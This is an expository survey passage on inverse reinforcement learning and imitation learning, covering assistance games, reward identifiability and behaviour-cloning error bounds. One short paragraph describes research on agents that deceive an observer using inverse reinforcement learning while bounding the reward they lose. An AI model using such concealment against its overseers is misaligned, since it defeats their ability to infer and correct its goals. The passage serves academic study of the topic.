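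They illustrate the value of learning during the game with a thief who visits either a museum or a gallery on each of two nights, while a guard watches one of them. The museum is worth θ to the thief and the gallery 1 − θ, and the guard's presence halves the takings. Old records imply that θ is 1/3, but the thief's preferences have changed and θ is now 2/3. A guard who trusts the records watches the gallery both nights and loses 2/3 each time, or 4/3 in total. A guard without records tosses a coin on the first night, sees the thief at the museum and watches it on the second. This guard's expected loss is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

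But if the records had been correct, the guard who trusted them would have lost only 2/3. The other guard is also too trusting, because a thief who went to the gallery first as a bluff could expect 1/4 on the first night and 2/3 from the unguarded museum on the second, a total of 11/12. A defender in a game like this needs a strategy that allows for bluffs, which the dual game is meant to provide.

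On random networks with 6 to 10 nodes, attackers earned less on average against the new defence than against one based on past attacks. The older defence again assumed a target that usually differed from the real one, so the experiment mainly shows that defenders do worse when they rely on outdated records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deception has limited value because the attacker must eventually go for its real target.

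Concealment also reduces the reward an agent earns. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives methods for misleading an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning, with upper limits on how much reward the agent gives up.

### Several people teaching one learner

A person may want to help a robot learn and still have a reason to mislead it if other people are teaching it too. Suppose two couriers train one delivery van, which imitates their average spending on tolls. The first demonstrates 1 euro per trip, and the second wants the van to spend 3. If the second courier honestly demonstrates 3 euros, the van will spend 2. If the second courier demonstrates 5 euros instead, the van will spend 3.

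Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, found the same incentive in a small grid where a robot applied maximum entropy inference to two people's combined demonstrations. The second person did best with an honest demonstration if their preferences overlapped, but with a misleading one if they did not.

A theorem from voting theory implies that no rule for combining the traces can fully solve this. Suppose people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations. If a deterministic rule gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

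Increasing the reward that people lose through dishonest demonstrations can discourage dishonesty. Suppose that each person repeatedly chooses among several options and receives the reward for each choice, after which the robot chooses once for everyone. If someone's favourite option is worth 0.5 and the next best 0.4, they lose at least 0.1 with every dishonest choice. Someone who is dishonest in more than 10% of T rounds loses more than 0.01T, but can gain at most 0.5 from the robot's choice. With more than 50 rounds, anyone that dishonest loses more than they can gain. This protection is weak for most robots, which people train for a short time and then use for years.

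### A house-building assistant

Researchers now usually call the cooperative version an assistance game. Until recently they had solved only small ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point whenever one of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 for each mistake.

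A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

Training required a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models of their behaviour. Models that simply maximised reward built too fast and predicted people's actions badly. Behaviour cloning predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because its errors accumulated. The best model overall combined the two approaches, using a cloned policy to guide a planner.

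The table compares AssistanceZero with an assistant that imitated an expert human helper. The first three columns of results come from tests with the simulated person, and the ratings come from real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
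| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

The comparison favours AssistanceZero in one respect, because it practised in a simulator that scored it against the true plans, while the imitator learned the helper's role from about nine recorded sessions. The results show the benefit of planning with an uncertain goal and a realistic model of the person. They don't test whether it helps to treat people as teachers, because the simulated builder was trying to finish the house, not to teach. Treating the demonstrator as a teacher is hardest to justify for old traces, where the demonstrator had no learner in mind.

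*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to language-model agents, whose users describe open-ended goals in words and may change those goals. Its method stores the possible goals as sentences, so people can read the goals the agent has inferred and its confidence in them.

Finding the best pair of strategies for two players remains difficult even in a simple repeated game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* where a person's preference can change every round and an assistant sees only the person's action before replying. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. Their efficient algorithms eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. They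 prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

The players learn faster if they agree in advance on a table that translates sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the assistant. Their total shortfall from the 63% benchmark then grows roughly with the square root of T, the number of rounds. Without the table, the shortfall is only guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 100 and 1,000.

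## 2017 to 2026: how much of the reward can be recovered

A learner can infer the wrong reward even when the demonstrator has no reason to mislead it. Suppose a robot in a corridor can step left or right, and its traces always show it walking right until it leaves through a door at the right-hand end. A reward of 1 for reaching the door would explain this, and so would a reward of 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. Both make walking straight to the door optimal, so more traces from this corridor can't show which one the robot has. If the door is moved to the left-hand end, a robot with the first reward walks left to reach it, while a robot with the second walks right and stays at the wall.

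A learner has to account for this difference when planning for a new corridor, but can ignore it when it only has to match the expert in the original one, as Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004.

### Potential shaping

One general form of this ambiguity comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards for progress so that a robot learns faster. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward to

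R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This never changes which policy is best. Along any trace, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first remains. It depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does, so all policies gain or lose the same amount. Watching a noisily rational expert doesn't reveal the shaping either, because shaping lowers Q*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between the actions' Q* values.

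Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other added term is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

Subtracting Φ(s) prevents the robot from earning rewards by going in circles. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the added rewards around any loop must sum to zero when there is no discounting. In the corridor, suppose steps right earn 1, steps left earn 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot three steps from the door then earns 2.71 by walking out, but about 5.26 by stepping right and left forever.

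Shaping is harmless as long as the learner computes it from s′, the state where the robot actually lands. But many learned rewards depend only on s and a, and these have the old dynamics built in. In the corridor, let the true reward be 1 for reaching the door, and let Φ be the value of each square under the best policy. The shaped reward is then 0 for every step right and negative for every step left, such as −0.19 in the square next to the door. These rewards are the actions' advantages, meaning how much worse each action is than the best one. Stored in a table of squares and actions, they only copy the policy, and they favour steps to the right wherever the door is.

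### Separating the reward from its shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the shaping by changing the discriminator used in adversarial imitation. Their discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from the expert:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

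Here π is the learner's own policy, and g and h are neural networks. The network g is meant to learn the reward, while h absorbs the shaping. Training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record its moves.
2. Adjust g and h so that D separates the expert's moves from the learner's more accurately.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.
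4. Repeat, then keep g and discard h.

In ordinary adversarial imitation, the reward disappears when training succeeds, because D is then 0.5 everywhere. Here D also ends at 0.5, but only when exp(f) equals the expert's action probabilities, so f still contains information about the expert. By itself, f is only the advantage. But g has a single number for each state, so it can't represent that right is better than left in a given square, and that information has to go into h.

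Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if each action has only one possible outcome in each state, the true reward depends only on the state, and the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model. The proof also requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

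A chessboard shows why the links between states matter. If every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, a bonus for black squares has no effect on behaviour, because the agent is on black every second step whatever it does. An inferred reward could include such a bonus, and no demonstration would contradict it. If a new rule let the agent stand still, the bonus would keep it on a black square.

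Their theorem about transfer also covers random moves, but its condition is too weak for that case. If every action sends the agent to one of two rooms by a fair coin toss, the rooms are linked, as the condition requires, but the agent behaves identically under every reward that depends only on the room. The proof wrongly treats states with equal potential on average as if they all had equal potential. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that don't depend on actions, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

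### A changed maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, where a wall forced it to go round on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows average scores on the true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

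| What the learner took to the new task | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from adversarial imitation | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Inferred reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Inferred reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. A learner could use the inferred rewards to practise in the new environment, whereas the copied policy ran unchanged. This advantage alone doesn't explain the result, because the reward on states and actions allowed the same practice and failed. In the maze, that reward did slightly worse than the copied policy.

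The ant still scored less than half of what it did with the true reward. Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower the score even without transfer. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running task, the method scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions but only 892 with a state-only reward. A courier who dislikes left turns has a preference about actions, which g can't represent if the state is only the courier's position. The method therefore achieves transfer by assuming that the true reward depends only on the state, which the traces don't show.

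### What makes a reward identifiable

A reward is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour would determine it, perhaps up to a constant. Cao and colleagues worked out what remains unknown when the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known noise level λ, the inverse of the sensitivity β. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

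R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′))

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. So if the noise model is known, the reward is determined up to one free number per state. With five states and two actions, there are ten unknown rewards but only five independent action frequencies, which leaves five free numbers.

Data from a different situation can determine reward values that more data of the same kind can't. Suppose a courier with discount factor γ chooses between two roads. Let x be the difference in immediate reward and y the difference one step later, after which the roads are equivalent. The courier's choices reveal x + γy, but not x or y separately. Now suppose this sum is 2 for a courier with γ = 0.9, and 1.2 for a courier with the same reward and γ = 0.5. Then y must be 2 and x 0.2.

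Cao and colleagues proved the general version. The policies of two agents with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if the agents' discount factors or dynamics differ enough. Records from before and after a bridge closure might suffice, for example. The result assumes exact knowledge of both policies, and small errors in estimating them can cause larger errors in the reward. If an estimate of one of the sums above is off by 0.1, y is off by 0.25. If the second courier's discount factor were 0.85 instead of 0.5, the same error would put y off by 2.

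A time limit can have a similar effect, because an agent near the end of a run has less future to consider. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) analysed this case for moves whose outcomes are certain and a reward that doesn't change over time. In Cao and colleagues' version, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d moves, and acts for at least d + 1 steps. A robot that starts against the left wall of a five-square corridor can reach every square and the door within five moves, so runs of six steps suffice. The researcher must know the policy at each step and any reward for the final state. The method fails on the chessboard, because every route back to the starting square has an even number of moves.

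Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unaffected. They found two such changes for Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy experts. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. Suppose a street leads to the depot half the time and to a traffic jam otherwise. A reward of 2 for the depot and 0 for the jam averages 1, and so does the reverse. If roadworks elsewhere raise the chance of reaching the depot to 90%, the averages become 1.8 and 0.2. Two rewards that produce the same plans in the original city can therefore produce very different plans after a change.

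### Goals and irrationality

All these results assume a known link between what the expert wants and what the expert does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, asked what happens if a researcher has to infer that link too. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the observed policy.

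Any policy is compatible with every reward if the planner, which turns a reward into actions, is also unknown. A courier who always takes the toll road may want to save time and plan well, or may want to waste time and always choose the worst route for doing so. The courier may also be following a fixed habit, which is compatible with any reward. Observing more behaviour can't rule out any of these explanations, because the argument already assumes that the researcher knows what the courier would do in every situation.

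Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and showed that it doesn't rule out the absurd ones:

1. Take the shortest sensible pair. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, so a description of the policy needs at most a few more symbols than the pair.
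2. Given the policy, a short addition creates an absurd pair. One is a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest sensible pair.

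Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible pair also adds only a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true description of a person is probably longer than the absurd descriptions, because it has to separate the person's biases from their goals. The proof does not specify the size of the fixed addition, so simplicity might still favour the right pair in a particular case, but there is no general reason to expect this.

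They conclude that researchers need assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Jarrett and colleagues agree that some assumptions are unavoidable but argue that they can be weaker than perfect rationality. In their framework, the researcher fixes some parts of the planner and infers the rest. For example, the researcher could fix what a clinician is trying to achieve and infer how biased the clinician's beliefs are. The accuracy of the inference then depends on whether the fixed parts are right.

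Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data on several tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but it required replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

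In practice, researchers pick a model of the expert and hope that it is close enough. The effect of an error depends on which part of the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a wrong sensitivity β in the Boltzmann model is tolerable because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. In the earlier example of a courier who takes a free road 80% of the time, a wrong β changed the estimate of v only because the model fixed the weight on minutes at 1. If neither weight is fixed, an error in β multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

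They also showed that the standard models are not robust to errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. If the courier has γ = 0.5, x = 0.2 and y = 2, the choices reveal that x + γy = 1.2. A researcher who knows y but assumes that γ is 0.9 would calculate x as 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6. The courier slightly prefers the first road for its immediate reward, but the inferred x implies the opposite.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that very small errors in the model of a person can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Rare actions can cause this. At β = 0.2 per minute, a courier who takes a certain road once in a million trips appears to consider it 69 minutes worse than the alternative. If the courier takes it once in a thousand trips, perhaps after misreading a sign, the estimate falls to 35 minutes,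 although behaviour has changed on less than 0.1% of trips. The paper also gives conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

### Planning with every reward that fits

Some researchers now work with the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards consistent with the observed behaviour, instead of choosing one reward early. Choosing what to do in a new environment then requires a further rule. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides the existing rules into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any reward in the set, which may not be the right one, "worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible loss, and "on-average" methods minimise the average loss.

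In the first courier example, v lay between 1.6 and 7, and the courier next had to choose between a free 25-minute road and a 20-minute road with a 2-euro toll. A best-case method might pick v = 2 and take the toll road. If v is really 7, the toll road is worse than the free road by the equivalent of 9 minutes. A worst-case method takes the free road, because the free road is worse than the toll road by the equivalent of 1.8 minutes at most. An on-average method also takes the free road if all values of v in that range are equally likely.

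Averaging requires a decision about how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before any data arrive. They choose a different range of rewards, which gives every policy the same total weight. The average over the feasible part of this range, called the centroid, has a simple formula. For an expert who never makes mistakes, it is

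- 1 for the expert's action in each state that the expert visits
- 0 for the other actions in those states
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in a state that the expert never visits

For a maximum causal entropy expert, the centroid is log π(a | s).

If the model of the expert is right, planning with the exact centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward, even if the expert was noisy. For a perfect expert, the number of traces needed to find the centroid exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

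N ≥ log(number of visited states / δ) / (probability that a trace includes the rarest of these states)

With 100 states, a rarest state that appears in 1% of traces and δ = 0.05, this is about 760 traces.

In a new environment, the guarantee is much weaker, because the policy minimises the average loss over the chosen rewards and the true reward may be far from average. With no information beyond the behaviour, averaging over rewards leads back to something close to copying. In the states that a perfect expert visits, the centroid is the same as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, a reward of 1 for doing whatever the observed policy does. In the corridor, it favours steps to the right in every square the robot visited, so it fails when the door moves. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, the new environment reversed the effect of each arrow, and the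 learner tried to repeat the expert's actions.

### Assuming that the reward is simple

Additional assumptions can reduce the number of rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two such assumptions for rewards that may change during a run, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. Even more rewards fit if the reward can be different at every step.

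The first is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm starts at the end of the run and finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. It then finds the longest such stretch before that one, and repeats until it reaches the start. They proved that this takes polynomial time and finds the smallest possible number of changes, though the true reward may have changed more often.

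In tests on a 5 by 5 grid with runs of 50 steps and five true changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the expert's exact policy. When it had only traces, it needed 8 million to find all five every time. It found 3.5 changes on average with 1 million traces and 1.1 with 200,000.

The second assumption is that the rewards at all steps are weighted sums of a few unknown features. Minimising the number of features directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier convex problem that usually gives a similar answer. They inferred rewards in an open grid from the expert's exact policy, then used those rewards to plan in two new grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares where the agent stayed put 80% of the time. The table shows how well each policy predicted an agent that was optimal in the new grid, measured by log probability (closer to zero is better).

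| Policy | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the few-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Expert's old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Planned with a maximum entropy reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Planned with an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The few-features reward transferred almost perfectly, but the true reward had only two features, as the method assumes. The maximum entropy method assumed a constant reward, although the true one changed. It did worse than the expert's old policy in both grids, so planning with a badly chosen reward can be worse than not inferring one.

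### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Adding demonstrators can also shrink the feasible set, even if none of them is an expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the researcher knows an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible value. Each limit rules out the rewards under which that demonstrator's shortfall would be larger, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit.

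For example, suppose two couriers try to minimise minutes + v × euros and can choose from four plans: 24 minutes and 9 euros, 30 minutes and 2 euros, 35 minutes and 1 euro, or 40 minutes and no tolls. The first courier uses the second plan and the other uses the third. If we assume that each is within 1 minute of the lowest possible cost, the first courier's choice puts v between about 0.7 and 5.5, and the second's puts it between 4 and 6, so v must be between 4 and 5.5. But if v is really 2.5, the second courier's cost is 2.5 minutes above the lowest possible, so the assumed limit of 1 minute was wrong and the method has excluded the true value of v.

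If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set or removes the true reward. Kim and colleagues also give two guarantees on how close the set comes to the one a perfect demonstrator would have provided. One applies if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The other applies even if all of them are poor, as long as each sufficiently wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit. For this to work, the stated limits must be close to the true shortfalls.

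They tested the second case on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The score measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

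The method picks a single reward from the set by maximising the reward gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be bad, as in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*. Its guarantees apply to a single environment with fixed dynamics. Even the set from a perfect demonstrator, which is the best the method can recover, may contain rewards that favour different policies when the dynamics change.

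## 2021 to 2026: copying and reward inference compared

A learner that stays in the expert's environment needs only a small imitation gap, not the true reward, and behaviour cloning can achieve that too. Since 2021, researchers have derived guarantees on this gap for both cloning and reward inference, so it is now possible to compare how many traces each needs and what other information each requires.

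### Whose states, and which functions

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) described a large family of imitation methods as moment matching. A moment is the average of some function of states and actions, such as minutes driven, so Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations are moments. The learner tries to match the expert's moments, while an adversary looks for the function whose average differs most between learner and expert. Let ε be that largest difference, averaged over the steps of the task. The table gives the largest possible imitation gap in a task of T steps, leaving out constant factors.

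| What the method compares | What it needs besides traces | Largest gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the learner's own runs | The environment or a simulator | εT | Adversarial imitation |
| Long-run values of actions in the expert's states | Nothing | εT² | Behaviour cloning |
| Long-run values of actions in the learner's states | The environment and an expert on call | εHT | DAgger |

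The imitation gap is T times the average difference in true reward per step between the expert's runs and the learner's. For methods that compare rewards, the true reward is one of the functions the adversary can choose, so this average is at most ε and the gap is at most εT.

A cloning method never runs the learner, so it can compare actions only in states that the expert visited. To bound the reward this can lose, we can compare runs of T steps in which the expert chooses the first k actions and the learner chooses the rest. Increasing k by one replaces one of the learner's actions with the expert's, in a state that the expert reached. That action can affect the reward at all the remaining steps, so a mismatch of ε can reduce the total reward by up to about εT. Going from k = 0 to k = T takes T such changes, so the total loss can be up to about εT².

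If the learner can query an expert, the DAgger proof applies. H is the same quantity as u in that guarantee, the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake in one step, H is about 1, and the bound is about as good as the one for reward matching.

H can also be as large as T. Suppose that one wrong action sends a vehicle over a cliff, where it stays for the rest of a 100-step task, and that the tolerance ε is 0.001. A clone could go over the edge at the first step with probability 0.1 and make no other mistakes. In the expert's states, this is a mismatch of 0.1 at one step out of 100, which averages 0.001 and so is within the tolerance. But the clone loses the reward from all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, so the gap is 10, or εT². A method that compares rewards in the learner's own runs would measure a mismatch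 of 0.1, because the vehicle spends 10% of the time at the bottom of the cliff. To meet the tolerance, the learner can fall in only one run in a thousand, which reduces the gap to 0.1, or εT.

The comparison keeps ε fixed, although the same ε is much harder to reach for some methods than for others. If the learner errs with probability 0.001 at every step, it spends about 5 of the 100 steps at the bottom of the cliff, whether or not it trained in a simulator. Swamy and colleagues proved that when mistakes do this much damage, a fixed error rate in even one state can produce a gap that grows with T². Reward matching keeps the gap at εT only if the learner makes mistakes less often as the task gets longer.

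Reward matching also involves a harder search. If a task has 20 steps with three actions at each, and every action leads to a different state, a reward-matching learner may have to search 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, complete routes. A cloning method chooses among three actions in each of the 20 states on the expert's route, or 60 options in all. In Swamy and colleagues' tests on two simulated control tasks, cloning matched the expert once it had enough traces. On one of them, a running task called HalfCheetah, their reward-matching method needed far fewer traces, but unlike cloning, it could practise the task.

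### Counting traces instead of steps

The εT² bound suggests that cloning needs many more traces as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often wrong. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s). Let |Π| be the number of policies in the policy class, n the number of traces and R the largest possible total reward. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the class contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ

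imitation gap ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the task doesn't appear, except through R. If each step is worth up to 1, R equals T and the gap grows linearly with T. The argument has four steps:

1. Minimising the logarithmic loss means choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded traces most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the learner's distribution over complete traces can be from the expert's. This limit depends on log|Π| and n, but not on T.
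2. When the expert is deterministic, the same limit controls the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in one of its runs.
3. That probability is the same in the expert's runs as in the learner's, because both visit the same states until they first disagree.
4. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, so the gap is at most R times this probability.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate policies and wants a gap of at most 5% of the maximum reward, with 95% confidence. The formula gives about 1,700 traces, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. Keeping the gap below a fixed number of minutes instead would require twice as many traces each time the task doubled in length.

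This is consistent with the earlier bound. The penalty grows quadratically with the length of the task if the error per step, ε, stays fixed, but linearly if the number of traces stays fixed. In the cliff example, the clone disagrees with the expert in 10% of runs. If the researcher collects the same number of traces for a 200-step version of the task, and the clone again falls in 10% of runs, the gap rises from 10 to 20. The error per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, because the single mistake is now one step in 200, so εT² is also 20.

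Each of the theorem's conditions matters. For example, if the learner uses a separate policy for every step, with 1,000 candidates for each, a 100-step task has 1,000¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. The same formula gives a requirement of about 111,000 traces, and this number grows with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues consider the favourable case typical because modern neural policies nearly always share their weights across steps.

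The quadratic penalty can return if the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy and even its best member errs on some share of the steps. The human driver's policy in the 2011 kart test was probably neither deterministic nor an exact linear function of the screen image, so the theorem is compatible with cloning's poor results there.

For experts who vary their actions, the gap can be as large as √(σ² log|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. In the worst case, σ grows with T, and the number of traces needed to keep the gap below a fixed amount grows with T². No method can avoid this in general, even if it can query the expert during training. If no single action changes the expected total reward by much, the number of traces needed again grows linearly with T.

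No method can avoid the linear growth for deterministic experts on every task. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method has a gap of order T/n for at least one possible expert. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, can ask the expert for advice and can easily undo mistakes. Online methods like DAgger can therefore beat cloning only in particular tasks. In one such task, the expert starts with a complicated random choice, and a simple correction afterwards makes up for any mistake. A clone has to learn the complicated choice, while a learner that can query the expert only needs to learn the correction.

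To test the theory, they trained clones on runs of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was the same at every length. In Walker2d, the clone's shortfall hardly depended on the length of the run. In BeamRider, the shortfall fell slightly as runs got longer, possibly because a longer run contains more state–action pairs.

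These tests closely met the theorem's conditions, because the expert was a neural network that always took its most probable action and the clone had the same architecture. In two other tasks, driving a car between obstacles and completing sequences of brackets with a small language model, longer runs did increase the shortfall. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy, which had to be more complex for longer runs. Squared error did about as well as the logarithmic loss in Walker2d and the car task, so the tests don't show that the logarithmic loss was responsible for the good results.

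### Errors that grow exponentially

A learner can exactly match a courier's discrete choice, such as whether to turn left, but it never exactly reproduces a continuous action such as a steering angle. With continuous actions, nearly every run contains a disagreement, so a bound on the probability of any disagreement is useless, and the analysis needs to consider how fast small errors grow.

Suppose a van's drift from the centre of its lane halves at every step if nobody touches the wheel. The expert stays in the centre, so the demonstrations contain little information about how to react to a drift. If a clone steers further the same way, adding 0.6 times the current drift at each step, the drift grows by 10% per step instead of halving. A drift of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

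Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a similar growth in error can be unavoidable, even in tasks where the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and small disturbances fade exponentially both without control and under the expert's control. If the learner's policy is a smooth function of the state, with at most random noise that doesn't depend on the state, its error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T.

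The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and expert. The learner can't tell from the traces which world it is in. Each expert's steering is stable in its own world but unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that copies the recorded actions well enough is therefore unstable in at least one of the worlds.

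The result depends on the form of the learned policy, not on how the learner found it, so it applies to cloning and to inverse reinforcement learning from fixed data. It holds only if the learner doesn't know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that some procedures avoid the problem when the dynamics are known, though these may take too much computation to be practical.

The exponential growth is a worst-case result, and Walker2d shows that the worst case isn't typical. The figure's joints move continuously, yet the clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run. The theorem of Foster and colleagues doesn't explain this, because a clone can't get close to a deterministic expert with continuous actions by the theorem's measure of distance. Another theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues may explain it. It shows that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's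 traces are spread widely enough around the usual path.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explained why two existing robotics practices improve behaviour cloning. In action chunking, the policy looks at the state, predicts several actions and carries them all out before looking again. If disturbances fade by themselves, this gives them time to do so before the policy can react wrongly. For example, a drift that halves at every step falls to 1/256 of its size in eight steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the policy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, however long the task is. Their guarantee assumes that the learned policy would be stable in some simulated version of the task, whose dynamics need not match the real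 ones.

Predicting a chunk of several actions helps only if the robot carries out the whole chunk, not just the next action. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. On HalfCheetah, where disturbances grow without constant correction, chunking severely hurt performance.

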